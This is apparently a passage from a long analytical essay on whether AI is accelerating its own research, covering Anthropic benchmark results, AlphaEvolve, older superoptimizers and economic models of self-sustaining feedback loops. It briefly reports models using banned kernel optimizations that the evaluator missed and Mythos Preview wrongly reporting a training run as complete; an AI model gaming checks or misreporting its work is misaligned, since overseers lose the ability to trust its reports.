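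In another of Anthropic's tasks, the model has to speed up a kernel. Here the company reports the best run instead of the average. Opus 4's best kernel was 73 times as fast as the starting one, Opus 4.5's was 252 times, and Mythos Preview's was 399 times.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 estimates how much human work such kernels represent. A fourfold speed-up takes an expert about one hour, a 200-fold speed-up about eight hours, and a 300-fold speed-up about 40 hours. The size of a speed-up is therefore a poor guide to how hard it was to find, since going from 200-fold to 300-fold takes about 32 more hours, compared with seven for going from fourfold to 200-fold. For the training-code task, Anthropic gives no estimate beyond the first fourfold gain, so the difference between a fourfold and a 52-fold speed-up could represent a day of human work or several weeks.

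Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor on the kernel task, with a best speed-up of 190 times. But when Anthropic gave it an experimental scaffold (the software that supplies a model with tools and prompts), it reached 427 times, more than Mythos Preview later reached with the standard scaffold. The new scaffold therefore helped more than the newer model did. These are single best runs, so chance may explain part of the difference.

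Anthropic used to include two versions of the kernel task that banned certain optimizations, but it stopped trusting them, according to its system card for Opus 4.5. The scaffold repeatedly prompted the model to consider whether it could do more, which often led it to use the banned methods, and the evaluator didn't notice. A higher score could therefore reflect either better engineering or more willingness to break the rules. The figures above come from a version without these restrictions.

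Progress was slower on tasks where the model couldn't gain so much just by removing waste. In one, the model has to build a program that forecasts a series of measurements. The lowest error on the hard version fell from 6.15 with Opus 4 to 4.55 with Mythos Preview, or by 26%, and roughly three-quarters of that came with the last model. On a set of small research projects based on Anthropic's own work, the score rose only from 0.604 with Opus 4.5 to 0.65 with Mythos Preview, while the speed-up on the training-code task tripled. (The two scales aren't equivalent, since a score out of 1 can't triple from 0.604.)

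An outside partner of Anthropic tested whether models could rediscover the ideas behind an unpublished machine learning project. Opus 4.6 found two of the five main ideas and Mythos Preview found four, which the partner estimated would take an experienced engineer several days to a week. This is better evidence that newer models are better researchers, because the task required insights about algorithms. But Mythos Preview tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. The partner noted that the task was unusually easy to verify and gave fairly fast feedback.

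Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement. It chose 129 moments when its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged the suggestions against what the researcher had done. The judge preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. But Anthropic had chosen these moments because the researcher had done badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

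### Code that people have already tuned

The savings that matter for a feedback loop are in code that specialists have already improved. METR's experiment with the NanoGPT speedrun is the best public test of whether better models find larger savings in such code. The two oldest models found none and the newer ones found some, but Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by only half a percentage point, a difference that one lucky idea could produce. Kernel searches show a similar pattern. In Kernel-Smith's search, Claude Opus 4.6's average speed-up was about 18% higher than Gemini 3.0 Pro's, a useful but modest advantage.

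Google DeepMind ran ablations on AlphaEvolve, experiments that remove one part of a system to see how much it contributes. It used two mathematical problems: finding ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications, and finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping, known as the kissing number problem.

AlphaEvolve did worse on the matrix problem when it used only a small language model instead of its usual mix of small and large ones. It also did worse on both problems without evolution, which meant the language model started from the same initial program every time. Google DeepMind averaged each result over three independent runs and concluded that every part it removed, including the background information in the prompts, had made a significant difference.

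A better model and a better search both helped, and the benefit of each may depend on the other. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, got no benefit from larger models. Its prompts contained only earlier programs, while AlphaEvolve's also include scores, instructions and background material, which a more capable model can probably use better.

Google DeepMind published no ablations for the scheduler, the Gemini kernel, the TPU circuit or FlashAttention. Google could easily repeat the search for tile sizes with a Gemini 4 model, using the same matrix shapes and amount of computing, to see whether the new rule beats the old one. A search takes days, and Google already sells AlphaEvolve with newer models, so it may well have done this without publishing the result.

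A much better model might still gain very little. Every matrix shape has a best tile size, and a rule can do no better than pick it every time. If the rule from 2025 comes within 2% of that limit on average, no later model can improve the kernel by more than about 2% through tiling alone. To save more, a model would have to find a different kind of improvement, such as a new kernel or a better training recipe. For the scheduler, even models from before Gemini 2.0 were good enough.

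### Why overall progress hasn't doubled

If better models made AI research much more productive, progress should speed up. Anthropic checks for one version of this, "dramatic acceleration", which it sets at roughly two years of progress in one year because of AI.

In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic scored its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the recent period as in the earlier one, depending on where the earlier period ended. Anthropic's progress therefore seems to have sped up, although few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

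Anthropic nevertheless concluded that AI had not doubled the pace. It interviewed the people behind the main advances, who said the models available at the time had not helped them significantly. This is the most direct evidence, but Anthropic concedes that it is also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the advances are secret. The company gave outside reviewers more detail.

The measurement also excludes Mythos Preview's own contribution to research, because it covers only the work that led up to that model. To assess that contribution, Anthropic relies partly on its staff, who estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company combines this figure with an estimate of how strongly progress depends on researchers' output, and calculates that overall progress is less than twice as fast. It thinks doubling the pace would take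 a productivity gain about ten times as large, partly because researchers also need computing power to test promising ideas at scale.

Such surveys are unreliable, and Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower than reported. The survey results also don't closely match the speed-ups on the training-code task. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the speed-up on that task doubled, but the median reported productivity gain was 100% in both surveys. The first survey mostly covered heavy users and the second a wider group, which may hide some improvement.

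Staff also made several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified.

Later models have not changed the conclusion. A commenter on *Over eight months of progress in two*, a LessWrong post about Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.7 was back on the trend from before Mythos Preview, and infers that Mythos Preview did not speed up Anthropic's research much. But Opus 4.7 came out within weeks of Mythos Preview, which left little time for any help to show. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5 is more relevant because the company had used Mythos Preview for months by then. It states that Opus 5 does not cross the threshold for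 dramatic acceleration and is not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers.

Anthropic made all these judgements itself. Crossing the threshold would commit it to further safety work, so it has some reason to delay announcing that a model has done so. But it also has a commercial reason to describe its models as powerful, and in the Mythos Preview card it admitted that it was less confident in its judgement than for any earlier model.

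A 17-fold rise on one task can have a much smaller effect on the whole training run. Suppose Google could apply such speed-ups to the Gemini kernel that takes up about 5.3% of training time. By Amdahl's law, making the kernel three times as fast, as Opus 4 did with Anthropic's code, would save 3.5% of the run. Making it 52 times as fast would save 5.2%, only 1.7 percentage points more.

The task is also much easier to check than most research, so the model can make many bad guesses without harm. In a similar set-up, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and received a score for each method they tried. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method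 did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Without a reliable score, Mythos Preview made mistakes that a good engineer would probably avoid. In one session, it reported that a training run had processed 100% of its data. When the user doubted this, it checked again and found that it had read the target instead of the actual progress. Someone has to catch such errors, but people can check only a limited amount of work. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and the company reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck.

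## How do these gains differ from those of earlier optimization tools?

People automated code optimization long before language models could write code. Google DeepMind calls AlphaEvolve a "code superoptimization agent" and traces superoptimization back to the 1980s. Computers have helped improve computers ever since, without runaway progress. If AlphaEvolve is only the latest of these tools, its 1% gain is weak evidence that a new kind of feedback loop has begun.

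### Search before language models

An ordinary compiler improves a program by applying a fixed series of rules, while a superoptimizer searches for the best program that does the same job. The original superoptimizer, by the computer scientist Massalin, tried every sequence of instructions, shortest first, until it found one that gave the right outputs on a set of tests. It could reach sequences of 12 instructions only because Massalin restricted it to between 10 and 15 kinds of instruction. Fifteen kinds allow about 130 trillion sequences of that length, while the nearly 400 kinds on a 64-bit x86 processor, the usual type in PCs and servers, allow more than 10³¹.

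Later systems made the search smaller. Denali searched only programs it could derive from the original with rules written by experts, so it depended on the experts having thought of the right ones. Another system searched once for short improvements and stored them in a database, but it could only replace up to six instructions with up to three, and some improvements can't be broken down into such small steps.

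Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, gave up on checking everything. Their system, STOKE, makes random changes to a program and gives each version a cost, which rises with the number of wrong bits in its output and with its expected running time. STOKE always accepts a change that lowers the cost. It accepts one that raises the cost with probability

e^(−β × increase in cost)

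where β sets how strict the search is. If β is 0.5 and a change raises the cost by 2, the chance is 37%. This lets STOKE pass through worse programs on the way to better ones, much as simulated annealing does. Fully verifying a program was too slow to do at every step, so STOKE used quick tests during the search and verified only the promising results. Google DeepMind combined tests and final verification in a similar way for FlashAttention 13 years later.

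STOKE's main example was a multiplication routine from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The standard compiler, with all its optimizations on, used four multiplications and combined the results. STOKE found a single instruction that does the same job. Its version ran 1.6 times as fast as the compiler's and slightly faster than the one experts had written by hand.

STOKE's 60% speed-up is much larger than AlphaEvolve's 23%. If Gemini's kernel, which takes up about 5.3% of training time, had become 60% faster, training would have been 2% shorter instead of 1%. However, STOKE's 60% comes from one selected example and is measured against a general-purpose compiler, while AlphaEvolve's 23% is measured against a rule that experts had designed for that kernel. STOKE's code was only slightly faster than code written by experts.

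Ordinary engineering has produced much larger gains for whole training programs. For example, overlapping computation with communication cut running time by 27% in Wongpanich and colleagues' best case. Google also already routinely used autotuners, which try many settings and keep the fastest.

### AlphaTensor

Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022), the forerunner of AlphaEvolve's matrix work, used reinforcement learning to search for ways to multiply small matrices with fewer multiplications. For 4-by-4 matrices, it found a method that uses 47 multiplications, two fewer than Strassen's, but the method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1.

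AlphaEvolve, a general system, then beat the best known methods for 14 matrix sizes by small margins. Among the new methods that avoid complex numbers, the largest reduction was 3.6%, from 56 multiplications to 54 for a 3-by-4 matrix times a 4-by-6 one.

The method with 48 multiplications uses complex numbers. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), the computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications. If the matrices contain ordinary numbers, as they do in most neural networks, the method could need 50 to 144 ordinary multiplications, which is more than the 49 in Strassen's method. Davis stresses that he isn't an expert in this area, but his argument is another reason to doubt that the method would speed up training.

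Davis also reports that DeepMind conceded AlphaTensor was a dead end, because its researchers could not extend it beyond the problem they had built it for. This makes AlphaEvolve's range more impressive. AlphaTensor also shows that an AI system can make a real discovery about the central operation of AI training without starting a feedback loop.

### Would the gains have come anyway?

An optimization adds to progress only until someone would have found it anyway. If engineers would have found AlphaEvolve's tiling rule four months later, AlphaEvolve saved 1% of four months of training, or 1.2 days. If they would not have found it during the 18-month life of a chip generation, it saved about 5.5 days.

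An autotuner could probably have found most of the kernel's 23% gain for the shapes in a long training run. If each of a block's three dimensions has 10 plausible sizes, there are 1,000 combinations. Testing them all at five seconds each would take less than an hour and a half per shape, which is very little for a run that lasts months. AlphaEvolve's rule has a bigger advantage in experiments, where researchers keep changing the shapes and would have to rerun the autotuner each time.

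The scheduling function is a stronger candidate for a gain that Google would otherwise have missed. Recovering 0.7% of a huge fleet is worth a lot of money, so Google's engineers already had a strong reason to look for a better function. Deep reinforcement learning, the obvious alternative, performed worse. But the winning formula has four terms and uses only addition and division, so an older evolutionary search connected to Google's simulator might well have found it. Such searches had succeeded on other scheduling problems.

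The TPU circuit edit was not beyond earlier tools, because synthesis tools made it too. The FlashAttention speedup is probably the best example of a gain that earlier methods would have missed. The compiler had already optimized that code without achieving the 32% speedup, engineers rarely edit compiler-generated code, and STOKE, an earlier optimizer, can't handle programs with loops. However, the speedup was for inference, so it doesn't show that AI is speeding up its own training.

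These are guesses about what would have happened, and Google could replace some of them with evidence. Davis asks how many attempts AlphaEvolve's results required, and how much human time and computing power those attempts took, including the failed ones. If engineers tried AlphaEvolve on a hundred parts of Google's software and it improved four, it is a less powerful tool than if it improved four out of five.

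### What AlphaEvolve does that older tools couldn't

AlphaEvolve is more general than earlier tools. Unlike STOKE and AlphaChip, it can both edit chip designs and write scheduling rules. In earlier evolutionary searches, people also had to specify by hand how the system could alter a program. AlphaEvolve instead uses a language model, which was trained on many kinds of code and can use instructions about a new problem.

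Davis doubts that AlphaEvolve works in languages other than Python, because he found no sign of experiments with any. He seems to have overlooked that it edited the TPU circuit in Verilog and also edited the compiler's intermediate code. He has a stronger objection to the system's range, which he considers "remarkably narrow" because it only works on problems with an automatic evaluator. But engineers can test many parts of a training system automatically, which leaves AlphaEvolve plenty to work on.

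Older superoptimizers also tended to find single replacements instead of general rules, according to *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026). For example, a superoptimizer might find that shifting a number's bits three places to the left is a faster way to multiply it by 8. The general rule is that a left shift of n places multiplies a number by 2^n. Language models may be better at producing general rules, and AlphaEvolve's rules for tiling and scheduling are also general.

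The saving in expert time is real but less new. Compilers spared programmers from writing machine instructions by hand, which probably saved far more work than AlphaEvolve has. Google DeepMind's figures also leave out the people who set up and checked the experiments, though the white paper's acknowledgements give some idea of how many there were. Five people co-led the scheduling project and three others made significant contributions. For the TPU circuit, one person led the work, another provided the evaluation infrastructure, and four verified the result. Some of this effort wouldn't have to be repeated, since engineers can reuse an evaluator.

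Google DeepMind describes the kernel result as a novel case of Gemini optimizing its own training, but earlier software has also optimized itself. Programmers often use a compiler to compile its own source code. If they've just improved its optimizations, the recompiled version runs faster but applies the same optimizations, so compiling it again brings no further gain.

A new Gemini model can produce ideas that the old one didn't, so the self-improvement loop can in principle continue. But the 1% cut in training time can explain almost none of the improvement from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 4. If Gemini 4 finds a much better kernel, it will mostly be because people gave it more computing power, better data and better training methods.

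Google could close the loop more directly by training its next language model on the programs AlphaEvolve finds, which are better than those the current model writes unaided. In May 2025 this was still a plan, which Google DeepMind called a natural next step and expected would probably improve the next AlphaEvolve too. The loop would then depend on better training examples and no longer be limited by a small saving in time.

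### Three meanings of recursive self-improvement

People who disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun often mean different things by the term. Cunningham and colleagues find that people now use it inconsistently, and they trace its popularity to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who extended I. J. Good's argument in the 2000s.

| Meaning | What it requires | Do AlphaEvolve's results at Google meet it? |
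|---|---|---|
| Contribution | A technology helps to improve itself | Yes |
| Full automation | AI designs and develops its successor without people | No |
| Acceleration | Each improvement makes further progress faster | Unknown, and a single 1% saving can't settle it |

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applies the term "recursive self-improvement" to AI that helps speed up AI research. That is close to the loosest meaning of the term, which fits almost any technology.

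In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark define recursive self-improvement much more strictly, as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. They write that "we are not there yet". AlphaEvolve doesn't meet this definition, since people chose its problems, wrote its evaluators, checked its results and trained the next Gemini. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios.

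Full automation wouldn't guarantee acceleration. AI systems might do all the research and double efficiency in the first year, but raise it by only 50% in the second and 25% in the third because good ideas keep getting harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues argue that diminishing returns or a bottleneck could prevent the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good thought would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

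Acceleration doesn't require full automation. People could still choose every research problem while better AI tools made each year's progress larger than the last. Showing this would require evidence that progress is speeding up and that AI is the cause, rather than more chips or researchers. Cunningham and colleagues therefore define self-sustaining acceleration with all such outside inputs held fixed.

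### How the people involved see it

Davis sees AlphaEvolve as a tool, no more an agent than a desk calculator or a C compiler. He finds Google's efficiency gains impressive, though he says he can't evaluate them properly. His comparison is a useful objection to hype, but a compiler applies rules that people gave it, while AlphaEvolve's language model proposes changes that nobody specified.

AlphaEvolve's developers called the gains "moderate" and said the feedback loops for improving the next AlphaEvolve take "on the order of months". They expected more from future versions because successes like these would encourage engineers to write reliable evaluators for more problems. The gains could plausibly grow this way, but that would depend on people's work as much as on better models.

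Favaro and Clark best answer the claim that this is all routine engineering by arguing that AI progress itself is mostly routine. Ideas as important as the Transformer come years apart, and in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If AI can do most of that work, each researcher can direct much more of it, even if AI never learns to choose good research problems. A tool can therefore speed up the field without being original. However, Anthropic acknowledges that the parts of the work that haven't sped up will limit the overall pace.

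Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees recursive self-improvement as "starting to happen" across the industry, but not yet in fully autonomous form, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. Amodei can see unpublished results, so his view deserves some weight. But faster progress could also come from more computing power, and METR's review of public discoveries found no dramatic acceleration in optimizations.

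Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that improves future models. He called this a first small step towards preventing "full RSI". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach dangerous capabilities, in which case the waiting periods would add up to 84 days.

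The real delay could be much shorter than that, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. If the new model would make research 10% faster, they lose only 1.4 days of progress by waiting 14 days. If it would make research twice as fast, they lose the full 14 days.

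## How strong must the feedback be to sustain itself?

How far a two-week wait sets Anthropic back depends on how much each model speeds up work on the next. In September 2026, Cunningham and eight other economists worked out how strong this feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating by itself. They roughly estimate that it has recently been a little over half that strong.

### Three links and a threshold

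The feedback loop has three links. Higher algorithmic efficiency makes a model more capable for the same computing power, a more capable model raises research output, and more research output raises algorithmic efficiency again.

Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in its output caused by a 1% change in its input. Suppose that 1% more efficiency makes a model 2% more capable, that each 1% of capability adds 0.5% to research output, and that each 1% of research output adds 0.8% to efficiency. The strength of the loop is the product of the three elasticities:

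2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8

If the feedback has a strength of 0.8, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to another 0.8%, which leads to another 0.64%, and so on. The gains shrink each time and add up to 5%. If the strength were 1.2, each gain would be larger than the one before, and progress would keep speeding up without any more people or chips.

The elasticity of the third link must also reflect that ideas get harder to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, companies have needed more and more researchers just to keep progress steady. This elasticity, called the return to research, is therefore the percentage gain in efficiency that 1% more research effort can sustain as ideas get harder to find.

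The table illustrates the threshold under three assumptions: the numbers of researchers and chips stay fixed, efficiency has just doubled in 12 months, and twice the research effort produces twice the pace.

| Loop strength | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no help from AI) | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 0.56 | 12 months | 16 | 22 | 30 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
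| 1.2 | 12 months | 10 | 9 | 8 |

The loop produces self-sustaining acceleration only if its strength is above one, but a weaker loop can still matter a lot. AI companies keep adding people and chips. If this alone tripled efficiency every year, a loop with a steady strength of 0.5 would eventually raise the yearly gain to ninefold, because each gain leads to another half as large (on a logarithmic scale).

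### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency, the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments all triple each year, so the return is about 1.

They estimate how efficiency affects capability using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises about 6.5 points each time computing power grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). They assume that better algorithms raise the score as much as an equivalent increase in computing power, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

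They have almost no evidence on the remaining link, from capability to research output, so they calculate how strong it would need to be. Each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

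To see how far reality is from this, they go back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time nobody had firmly established that AI made programmers faster, and one influential study found that it slowed experienced ones down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, because 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. The strength of the loop is then 6.5 × 0.09, or 0.59. (With logarithms throughout, it is 0.56.)

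In other words, doubling efficiency would raise research productivity by about 48%, but productivity would have to double to keep the pace from falling.

The fourfold gain is the weakest part of this calculation. It comes from a survey, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. The staff surveyed were describing Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8, so the 16-point distance may be slightly off. Making researchers four times as productive also doesn't quadruple research output if experiments still need the same chips.

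But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the effect has probably been growing. A model that can barely write working code hardly speeds up research, even if it is much better than its predecessor. The next table shows the strength of the loop when one assumption is changed at a time.

| Assumption | Loop strength |
|---|---|
| Fourfold gain over 16 points, as in the original estimate | 0.56 |
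| Staff became only twice as productive | 0.28 |
| Staff make up a third of research inputs, and the rest gained nothing | 0.19 |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 1.13 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 1.18 |

The last two rows are above the threshold. Both still use the survey's fourfold gain, so they are probably too high. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, research effort may also have grown faster than assumed. Even so, these rows show that the estimate of 0.56 isn't enough to tell whether the feedback is too weak today. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and write that they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

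### OpenAI's hundredfold increase

The use of AI in research has grown extremely fast since the period the calibration covers. According to *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's July announcement of a new family of models, the share of the company's research computing used to run AI models that write code for OpenAI itself grew 100-fold in six months. The number of tokens its agents used grew about 22-fold over the same period.

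The starting share must have been 1% or less, since a hundredfold increase would otherwise take it past 100%. It could have gone from 0.1% to 10%, or from 0.5% to 50%. OpenAI doesn't disclose the actual figures, and the strength of the loop depends on them.

Cunningham and colleagues' figures, based on a 2023 study, imply that one more point on the capabilities index is worth about as much as running 16–35% more copies of the old model. The effect on all research depends on how much of the research budget is spent running those copies. If computing takes up two-thirds of the budget and 10% of that computing runs coding agents, the loop's strength is only 0.07–0.13. If 50% does, the strength is 0.33–0.65. This method assumes that OpenAI divides its budget sensibly, so that its spending on agents reflects what they contribute.

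The increase also affects the return to research, but in the opposite direction. Suppose that running AI models takes 5% of the research budget. If that input grew 100-fold in six months while the other inputs grew at their usual pace, total research effort would grow 2.1-fold instead of 1.7-fold. If efficiency still grew at its old rate, the return to research would fall from 1 to 0.73, and the threshold would rise from 15% to about 21% per point.

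The hundredfold increase is good evidence that OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful, because computing power for research is scarce and they could have used it for experiments. But it doesn't show that the loop has crossed the threshold, and OpenAI cautions that such figures alone don't measure research progress. To update the estimate, outsiders would need to know the current share and whether efficiency is now growing faster.

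### When AI improves only one part

The calculation so far treats algorithmic efficiency as a single quantity that AI can improve as a whole, but the successes described in earlier sections were mostly in kernels and other code that a computer can easily test. Cunningham and colleagues cover this case with a version of their model in which AI can improve only one of two processes that training needs.

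Let A₁ be the efficiency of the process that AI can't improve, and A₂ that of the process it can. The computing costs of the two add up, so overall efficiency A follows from

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If both start at 2, A is 1. Improving only A₂ has the following effect:

| A₂ | Overall efficiency A | Effect on A of a further 1% gain in A₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.33% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 0.09% |
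| 200 | 1.98 | 0.01% |

Because of Amdahl's law, a tenfold improvement in A₂ raises overall efficiency by only 82%, and no improvement in A₂ can double it. The last column is also one of the elasticities in the loop, so the loop gets weaker as AI improves A₂.

The Gemini kernel that AlphaEvolve sped up takes about 5.3% of training time, so a 1% faster kernel makes training about 0.05% more efficient. Even if every 1% gain in training efficiency led to a 1% faster kernel, the feedback loop through this kernel would have a strength of about 0.05.

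A whole class of such improvements could still produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If AI quickly raised A₂ tenfold, the 82% gain would equal about six and a half months of ordinary progress at a rate of threefold per year. Infinitely fast code would add only about another month. Progress would then slow again unless AI had also learned to improve the other process.

A low ceiling ends the spurt sooner. If kernels start at half the chip's maximum speed, A₂ can rise only from 2 to 4. This brings overall efficiency to 1.33, a gain equal to about three months of ordinary progress.

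For the first few months, outside observers would find it hard to tell such a spurt from the start of a lasting acceleration. Knowing which kinds of improvement produced the gains would help.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI could also become much better at research on algorithms without becoming much better at anything else. The loop requires only the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms, not broad ones such as running a business or learning quickly in an unfamiliar setting.

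Suppose efficiency is accelerating with a loop strength of 1.2, but each 1% gain in efficiency also weakens the effect of further gains on broad capabilities by 0.3%. The effective loop strength for broad capabilities is then 1.2 − 0.3, or 0.9. Algorithms would improve faster and faster while progress in broad capabilities slowed. This could happen if training on checkable problems was enough to surpass people at optimizing code, but other skills needed data that nobody had.

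Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of efficiency on capability has stayed roughly constant, because scores on the capabilities index have risen steadily with the logarithm of computing power. But the index is built from benchmarks, which are more likely to be made from tasks that are easy to score, so it may not show a growing gap between narrow and broad capabilities.

The gap might also close suddenly. An AI system that was good only at optimization could discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while in use. Either discovery could make models better at many other things.

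### What could hold research back

The loop also weakens if research runs short of something that AI can't supply.

People still have to do the research tasks that AI can't. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models how this limits research output. With his parameter values, output can rise at most about sixfold if AI can do half of all research tasks, and about 370-fold if it can do 90% of them, however many copies of the AI are running. Whether human work is a serious bottleneck therefore depends on how quickly AI learns the remaining tasks.

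Additional AI researchers are of little use if they all have to wait for the same chips to run experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how well research labour can replace computing power. It fits two versions of its model, with inconclusive results. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this work that fixed computing power would prevent a runaway loop if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. The bottleneck is much weaker if researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Lion's trouble with scale suggests that small experiments are not always enough, but AI might find better ways to predict results at a larger scale.

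**Data.** Filtering out bad training text is mostly a one-time gain. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's pace of progress. In mathematics and coding, models can produce their own training data by attempting problems and checking the answers. This is harder in biology, where checking often requires a laboratory. AI could also help design new training problems.

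Adding researchers doesn't make a three-month training run finish sooner, though companies can partly get around this by repeatedly improving the same model in post-training.

Cheaper inference would let the same chips run more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues consider this effect weak at present, since the agents in METR's NanoGPT experiment gained little from spending more than a few thousand dollars. But its strength adds to that of the main loop, so it could in principle raise the total above the threshold.

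### The loop through revenue and chips

The table of doublings is for a fixed number of chips, but companies can spend the revenue from better models on more chips. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives the example of a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run. If it could do the work of a human expert, it might bring in $20 or even $200 an hour, and companies would buy as many as they could get.

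In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, this loop's strength also adds to the main loop's. Revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year. If tripling revenue took 16 points of capability, each point raised revenue by about 7%. If companies increased their computing power for training in proportion, this loop would have a strength of about 0.45. Adding the main loop's 0.56 gives almost exactly one.

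That total is only an illustration, and it is probably too high because some revenue growth comes from customers gradually adopting models that already exist. But it shows that two loops can together sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone.

The revenue loop is also slow, since new chips need factories, buildings and electricity. Local opposition can slow it further, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Investors pay for much of the expansion, so the loop depends on their expectations as well as on revenue. If they expect an acceleration, they can finance the chips for it in advance, but they can also lose confidence.

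### Estimates with a different verdict

Tadepalli, who works at the AI governance research institute GovAI, puts the odds that the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself at close to even. The model he published in October 2026 separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work a given number of chips can do on those tasks.

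He argues that neither kind of progress can replace the other. No number of copies of a weak model can do the work of a strong one, just as no number of first-year students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. But if AI could suddenly do many more tasks on the same chips, each task would get less computing power. Acceleration therefore needs a return above one for both kinds of progress.

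He estimates the return for capability at 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. He bases this mainly on METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled every four to seven months. For efficiency he estimates 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52, so doubling all the research ever done would slightly more than double the work the same chips can do.

When he varied the inputs at random within their uncertainty, 49% of the combinations led to a self-sustaining acceleration. The result depended mostly on how fast efficiency is growing. Acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so 49% is probably too high if those shortages matter.

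Tadepalli's result doesn't directly contradict Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 0.56. He calculates what would eventually happen if past trends continued as AI took over more tasks, whereas they estimate how strong the feedback has been recently, when people still did much of the work. The feedback could be too weak to sustain itself now but become strong enough later.

Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, take this view. They write that the gains have not yet reached the threshold but are likely approaching it. They also consider what would happen once AI did all the research, a case that Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examined earlier. Research labour would then grow in step with efficiency, so whether the feedback sustained itself would depend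 only on the return to research. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of this return between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If it stayed that high and nothing else ran short, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

The estimates of the return to research are therefore about 1, 1.07 and 1.2 to 1.9. All are close enough to the threshold that a modest error would change the conclusion about whether the feedback sustains itself. They also all depend on the growth of algorithmic efficiency, which is very poorly measured.

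### How long an acceleration could last

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold differently. His measure resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is above one when each infected person infects more than one other. It divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which further progress gets harder. More money or chips can speed up progress without changing this ratio, so fast progress alone isn't evidence of a self-sustaining loop. A loop that has just crossed the threshold may look like ordinary progress for a while.

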